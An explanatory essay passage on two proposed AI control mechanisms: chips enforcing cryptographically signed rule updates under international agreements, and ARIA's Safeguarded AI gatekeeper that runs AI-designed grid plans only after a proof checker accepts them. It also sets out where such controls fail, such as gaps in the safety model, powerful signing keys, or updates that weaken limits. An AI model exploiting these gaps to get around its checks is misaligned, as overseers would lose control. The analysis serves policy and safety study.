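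"Flexible" means that somebody can update the rules. The designers want this because nobody knows which limits will make sense in ten years, and a mistaken rule fixed in silicon would be as hard to repair as Parity's library. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes agreements in which countries set the rules together and the chips enforce updates that carry the right cryptographic signatures.

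Those signing keys would be upgrade keys for much of the world's AI. If one government held them, it might be able to disable its rivals' chips. Requiring signatures from several rival governments would make that harder, but any government with a veto could block an urgent repair. The proposal would move power from individual AI companies to whoever signs the updates. That could well be an improvement, since several governments might watch one another more closely than a company watches itself. But it would also create an extremely valuable target.

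The scheme was still a proposal in 2025, and no AI chip on sale included the full design. Its designers acknowledge that it is technically challenging. Any agreement would also have to deal with the many powerful chips already in use that lack the extra processor.

### The Safeguarded AI gatekeeper

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) took a more mathematical approach in Safeguarded AI, a £59 million research programme that David Dalrymple designed. Its central idea is an automated "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system act only within proven limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general method, which would apply to an electricity grid roughly as follows:

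1. Experts, with help from AI, write a mathematical model of the grid and a specification of what must not happen. For instance, the chance of a major blackout must stay below a stated level.
2. An AI system designs a way of running the grid and produces a proof that it meets the specification.
3. A separate program checks the proof, and the gatekeeper allows the design to run only if the proof is valid.

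Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, so the checker can be small and simple. Nobody has to trust the AI that produced the design, and that AI can't persuade the checker to accept an invalid proof. This avoids the main weakness of using one language model to judge another.

But the proof applies only to the grid in the model. If the experts left out a type of storm or a way to attack the control room, the gatekeeper may approve a dangerous design that has a valid proof. KelpDAO's verifier likewise signed correctly, but from false data. The method also works much better for tasks where safety can be defined mathematically. Engineers can state a safe range for a grid's voltage, but nobody has such a definition for an email that harms its reader.

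Whoever writes the specification decides how much risk is acceptable, and for whom. ARIA recognised this and included research on how groups of people could decide on specifications. Somebody must also update the model as the grid changes, and anyone who can do that may be able to weaken the limits. In 2025 ARIA was funding work on the underlying mathematics and tools, and no gatekeeper of this kind was running a national grid.

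The blockchain remedies would suit such a specification better than they suit a model's weights, because engineers can read exactly what changed in a specification. If someone proposed raising the specified blackout risk from one in a million to one in a thousand, the rules could require several engineers to sign the change, and a timelock would give the public a chance to object.
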